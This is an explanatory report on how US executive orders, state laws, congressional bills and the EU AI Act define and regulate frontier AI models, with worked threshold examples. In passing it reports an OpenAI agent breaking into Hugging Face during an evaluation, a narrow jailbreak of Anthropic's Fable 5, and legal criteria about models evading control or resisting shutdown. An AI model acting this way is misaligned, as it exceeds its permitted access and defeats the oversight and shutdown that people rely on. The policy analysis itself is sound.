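The next federal definition was a response to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Tom's Hardware reports that a preview version found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. Meanwhile, the administration considered several forms of review. An early, unsigned draft order would have made review mandatory, and a later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model.

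President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities alone, regardless of training compute, number of parameters or the developer's size.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold. The NSA is the military's signals intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The three agencies had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

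The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The phrase is not entirely clear. It follows the words about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director decides whether a given model crosses the threshold. The order gives neither decision to any other official, so the director probably makes both.

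The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order requires protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
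3. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which comes before the release to the public. The defensive part of the order also uses the designation. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, to covered frontier models.

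Section 3(c) of the order prevents anyone from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The government used one of those powers ten days after the president signed the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it set up.

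### The restriction on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not quickly separate users by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

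The government's criterion is uncertain. Anthropic reports that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

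This account comes from the company that had the most to lose, and it had a clear interest in minimizing the finding. If the account is broadly right, the government acted because a safeguard had failed in one instance. It applied neither a compute threshold nor the benchmark in the June order, which was not due until August. Under the 2023 order, by contrast, a model with dangerous abilities met the definition however well its developer had protected it.

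Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to help in specific circumstances, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The company suspected that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule that tolerates none would exclude every model on the market. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

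The restriction ended on 30 June, but it had probably already influenced another company. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

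The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, concludes from these events that the United States now effectively has a licensing system. It says the directive starkly contradicts the June order. This overstates the conflict in the wording, since section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises. The practical argument is stronger, because a developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's models has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

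Other critics reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the action as arbitrary licensing imposed after release. It also raised the suspicion that the real motive was the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, during which the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk. No public evidence proves this, and the Center for American Progress itself allows that another administration might have acted the same way. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argued that the voluntary approach was failing and that the country needed the kind of body the order had been written to avoid. It warned that unpredictable interruptions would push customers towards Chinese models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access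 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days allowed by the June order ended on 1 August. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had called for the government to design the framework with developers, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August.

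The confirmation concerned the framework for cooperation. The classified benchmark is a separate task with the same deadline, and whether the NSA had fixed the threshold by then is not publicly known. Nor has the government made public which models it has designated. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted the question of which models it covers among those without an answer. (Adam Conner also wrote the critique by Center for American Progress, so the two are not independent.)

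The critique describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This is a common meaning of "frontier model", but the order's definition is different. Under the order, a specialised model that excels at hacking but does poorly at everything else could qualify, while a leading general-purpose model with modest hacking skills might not.

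### A secret test compared with a public number

A direct test of hacking ability should indicate the danger of hacking better than training compute does, but it covers only that danger. The 2023 order also named weapons of mass destruction and escape from human control, and its reporting rules applied to any very large model, whatever its abilities. Under the 2026 order, a model that could help someone design a pathogen is a covered frontier model only if it is also good at cyberattacks. Like other capability tests, the hacking test is also unreliable and comes late.

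Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy should also make it harder for a developer to train a model to do well, or badly, on the benchmark's questions. But it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is set at a sensible level, as Hooker and others could with the 10^26 threshold.

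A public threshold is much easier to plan for, since a developer can work out for itself whether it will have to report. Under the 2026 order, the developer has to ask the government, which it can do while the model is still under development. This may be good enough for a large company in regular contact with officials, but Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the August briefing might have to decide whether to join a framework it had not read.

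Smaller developers complained about this almost immediately, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), published that week. In September, a coalition of left- and right-wing groups called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had largely missed the preview. They may also have the most at stake, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

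The secret test provides the least accountability. Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, or provide a way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the order itself to challenge a designation. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

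The choice of trusted partners matters because early access to a powerful model is valuable. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical case of an administration that grants access to one party's national committee before an election and refuses it to the other's. Nobody has shown that officials have done this, but the example illustrates how hard such favouritism would be to detect. The worry extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who feared that the government could use its role against companies it was in conflict with.

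Most of these problems come from keeping the procedure secret, which a classified benchmark does not require. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, which kinds of ability count, how long a review takes, how a developer can appeal and how many models it has designated. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* instead proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian body within NIST that already tests models, lead evaluation, and that Congress define each agency's role by statute. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), wants the June order strengthened so that decisions rest more on verifiable evidence and less on trust in institutions.

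### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence in general, not a new category of model. On the same day the president ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. In ordinary technical usage, superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human.

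The one-page accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes four layers of control. The companies monitor their models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for any attempt by a model to gain unauthorized access to computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes problems. An outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces the remedies.

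The accord covers more subjects than the June order, including biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. Its obligations are weaker, and it has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates set when officials met the signatories on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *EUA*, a report on the White House statement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The strictness of the controls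 will therefore depend largely on standards that the companies have not yet written.

The accord covers only the companies that signed it. Baker Botts mentions no compute threshold or capability test, and observes that the commitments do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry. This makes coverage clear, but dependent on who was willing to sign. Microsoft, which the Center for American Progress counts among the American companies developing frontier models, did not sign, and neither did the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. If a new company trained a model more capable than any the six signatories have made, the accord would not apply to it until it joined.

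## Where do state laws and the bills in Congress draw the line?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. Most of these laws and bills reuse the figure from the revoked Biden order, 10^26 operations, and add a financial test based on what a company earns or spends. This test usually determines which companies have the heavier duties.

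### California's first attempt

The final text of California's SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

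Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it selected models by size and cost. In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system but not to a small system making critical decisions.

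The first complaint is essentially Sara Hooker's, and it applies to any compute threshold. The second is stronger when the duties are heavy, because a developer whose harmless product is above the threshold must still meet them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. By then the expert report he had commissioned had given thresholds qualified support, but the larger change was in developers' duties, which under SB 53 are mostly to publish information and report accidents. These duties are close to what Heim and Koessler recommend when a law relies on a crude measure.

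### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research site. The definition no longer includes a dollar test. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

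SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the threshold, though pre-training alone would not. Including later training avoids one of the problems that reasoning models created for earlier proposals, but the count still leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers.

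A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to, and who has used or intends to use 10^26 operations of compute. The duties can therefore begin before training ends. The definition probably excludes a start-up that downloads somebody else's frontier model and adjusts it with a little compute, because the start-up itself has not used 10^26 operations.

SB 53 also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek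 penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

Because the definition uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company that earned $60 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition determines which risks a developer has to look for. Coverage depends on the threshold, so a developer above it has to comply even if its model turns out to be harmless.

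The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as cheaper models distilled from a frontier model. It defined a "large" developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 by setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and placing the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

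Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as similar to the California and New York laws, except that only Illinois requires third-party audits. In those other two states, outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish about their own compliance.

### From a plain compute test to three tiers

The simplest federal test is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. A developer could not release such a system without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

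Anthropic, which would be subject to any of these laws, had suggested drawing the line by a company's revenue or spending instead. Its July 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law gave as examples annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital equipment. Either would be enough, because an AI company can spend billions before it sells anything.

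In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Like California's law, it placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) says this would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says these companies would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

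The two representatives then turned the draft's frontier provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training much as California does. (The filed bill prints the number as "10✖26", which would literally be 260, but the sponsors' summary gives 10^26.) The bill's main innovation is two higher tiers based on both revenue and spending.

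| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
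| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The amounts are three-year totals, so $50 million is less than $17 million a year. Few companies that spend $1 billion on AI would earn so little, so the spending test will usually determine who falls in the middle tier. That test counts spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, which makes it much broader than the cost of one training run. Developers have to check both totals at the start of every month, which removes most of the delay in California's test.

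Companies must include their affiliates' revenue and spending, so a rich parent company should not be able to lower its AI laboratory's tier by moving it into a separate company. California's definition of an affiliate covers control exercised "directly or indirectly", but the federal definition refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal wording could leave out a parent that owns the laboratory directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

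In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The licensed verifier has the much harder job of judging whether the framework and the other precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as reducing catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Koessler and colleagues pointed out, in discussing risk thresholds generally, that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and the verifier would have to estimate the benefits too.

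The federal bill also covers more incidents than California's SB 53, because it includes the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if no one is hurt. SB 53 counts these as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury.

### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to all three tiers. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

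An order would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the outputs of the suspended one. Training such models could take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the order could reach some distilled models that a compute threshold would miss. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it probably wouldn't cover a student model trained by an unrelated company.

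The text filed in the House would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and later go to court. If the bill had been law in June 2026, it might have prevented the government from restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the way it did. This is uncertain because the government never explained its concern, and the clause does not prevent restrictions on other grounds.

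### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

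This bill uses training cost and revenue instead of a compute threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if the computing used to train it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, gives the cost threshold as $100 million or more. The bill counts only revenue from the system itself, whereas California counts all of a company's revenue.

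The cost test can be converted into compute, but the answer depends on the price of chips. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours:

5 × 10^7 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 operations

At $1 an hour, the same money buys twice as much computing, about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The cost test can therefore be stricter or looser than a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it becomes looser as computing gets cheaper. Two companies that train identical models could disagree about which cloud price to use, unless the department's rules settle this.

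Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill as introduced might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that it applies only to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. The breach began during an internal evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

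A few bills define the AI they cover by its capabilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The last two describe the danger much more directly than a compute figure. But like other capability tests, they can be applied only once there is a model to test, and some existing models arguably meet at least one of them.

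### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show how much the results of these tests can differ. Aster is a research laboratory with rich investors and hardly any customers. Birch sells a leading AI model to millions of people. Cedar is a large software company that trains its models efficiently and stays just below 10^26 operations. The computing costs assume H100 chips at $2 an hour.

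| | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Computing cost of that model | $417 million | $694 million | $111 million |
| Earned from that model last year | $60 million | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Company revenue last year | $60 million | $6 billion | $40 billion |
| Company revenue over 36 months | $80 million | $9 billion | $110 billion |
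| AI spending over 36 months | $4 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| **SB 53** | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Large | Very large | Not covered |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Birch is in the top tier everywhere. The other two companies get different results depending on the law.

California requires Aster to report on its models and accidents, but Aster earns too little to need a safety framework there. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and an annual audit because Aster has spent more than $1 billion and has just enough revenue. If its revenue over the three years had been $45 million, it would fall into the lowest federal tier, despite spending $4 billion. Because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, a laboratory that deliberately sells nothing until it has built a very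 powerful model could avoid most of the federal duties while building it. Anthropic's version, which joins the tests with "or", would have covered such a laboratory.

The Kill Switch Act would leave Aster out for the same reason, even though its model takes almost four times as much compute as Cedar's. Excluding Aster makes some sense if the main worry is a system that many people depend on or can misuse, but less if the worry is that a model will escape control, because that could happen before the model has earned any money.

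Cedar is the case that Newsom's veto message described. It has more money than Birch, and its model may be nearly as capable if its training methods are better, but it is not a frontier developer of any kind under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act because its model is not a frontier model. Its $110 billion of revenue doesn't matter because the financial tests apply only to companies already above the compute threshold. The Kill Switch Act would cover Cedar at $2 per chip-hour. At $1, its model would cost about $56 million, and none of the three measures would cover it.

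Such disagreements are probably less common than the example suggests, because today's best-known developers have both very large models and revenues. The thresholds matter more for new laboratories and for efficient developers that are catching up.

### What would happen to the state laws

Federal law can pre-empt state law, meaning it replaces state rules on the same subject or prevents states from enforcing them. The technology industry has wanted this for years to avoid following different rules in different states. President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast reported that the effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

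The Great American AI Act draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have applied their general laws and regulated models after their release. Hendrix reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. He reports that critics of its treatment of state law included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for discussion.

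The most common complaint was that the draft replaced a floor, which sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, with a ceiling, which prevents states from requiring more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that objection from Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He also called pre-emption a "generational mistake".

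The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower. The Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the change in a statement published by Capitol Releases but asked for improvements.

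The pre-emption would also last longer, because the bill has no expiry date. The three areas are the core of the state frontier laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. This suggests that the sponsors did not intend "new" to let states keep their existing obligations, although the word could be read that way.

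California would lose its requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois would lose its audits, because these fall within the three areas, although the federal bill has similar or stricter requirements. California's whistleblower protections probably fall outside those areas. They matter because the July bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, as the June draft did. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees, like other members of the public, could confidentially report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but an employer can break many of the bill's rules without causing an incident.

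The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but the pre-emption clause protects every "artificial intelligence developer", including those whose models are far smaller. If California lowered the threshold in SB 53 below 10^26, a company such as Cedar could argue that the federal law prevented the change, even though that law placed no duty on Cedar. California could reasonably reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and that two of the three areas depend on that term. A court would have to decide. The risk that neither law would cover such companies is greater because the Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them.

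### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will control which bills get a vote but will still need some Republican support. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 House votes if every member votes.

The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version and promised to release the full text later. The revised bill would pre-empt only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting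 and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Neither of these accounts mentions or rules out a change to the compute, revenue or spending thresholds, and the bill text had not appeared by late November. It is therefore unclear whether Aster would still be in the middle tier and Cedar still outside the law.

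A federal floor would in principle preserve stronger state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the July bill, while its whistleblower rules are stronger than anything in that bill. If each provision were compared separately, California would lose its deadline and keep its whistleblower rules. If whole laws were compared, a state might lose a useful rule because the rest of its statute was weaker. A state law that covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would presumably count as more protective, so states could regulate companies like Cedar.

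Lieu also wants states to be able to go further than federal standards, and he would reject a bill that stops them, according to a Bloomberg Government report cited by Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so his views will carry more weight in January. He hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

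Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, will be a new member of the next Congress. He now proposes federal safety requirements with independently verified standards.

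## How does the EU decide that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk?

Cedar, the hypothetical company that trained its largest model with 8 × 10^25 operations, falls outside both California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The EU's AI Act would cover it if it offered the model in Europe. Cedar's model used eight times the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and a company's revenue makes no difference. The Act is law in every EU country, including the G7 members France, Germany and Italy. It also binds foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, most of which must first appoint a representative there.

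The EU considers a general-purpose model to pose systemic risk if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is this capable if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Article 51

These rules apply only to general-purpose AI models. The Act defines such a model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

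According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks.
2. The Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

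High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 might not meet it in 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission does not read it as a fixed level. (The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.)

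A provider needs a way to tell whether its model meets this standard, and the Commission had not yet adopted official benchmarks when it issued the guidelines. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations in total.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

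The 10^25 figure entered the Act late in the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, while the European Parliament wanted legal duties. The compromise of December 2023 gave all general-purpose models fairly light duties and reserved the heavier ones for models with systemic risk, which a model is presumed to pose if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and the threshold as initial. It doesn't explain the choice of 10^25, so Sara Hooker's complaint that governments had not justified their figures still applies.

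A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would also meet the first condition if it matched the best models. Its provider would have all the duties from that moment. But the guidelines require a notification only when a provider crosses a numerical threshold, so the Commission would probably have to discover such a model itself.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *Annex XIII*, in Prighter's copy of the legal text, lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text. The Commission can also infer the compute from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training.

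Other criteria concern what happens after training, including how many businesses and individuals use the model, how autonomously it can act, and which tools it can access. The European Commission notes in its FAQ on the Act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation.

Designation could therefore reach many models that a compute threshold misses, such as a distilled model that nearly matches its teacher, or a modest model that becomes dangerous once it can run other software. It also partly addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model. But designation is difficult because the Commission has to compile the case itself, possibly without any information from the model's provider.

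A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

### Notifying the Commission

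A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, or after it learns that the model will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total.

Suppose a provider plans 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and decides months later to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The new total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the two weeks start when the provider knows it will reach that total, probably when it approves the extra training.

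The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. This is much less than President Biden's order required, because the EU covers testing and security in the duties that apply after classification. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

### Contesting the presumption

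A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider would support with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, size, training data and expected use of tools.

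The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider has a better chance of rebutting the presumption for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

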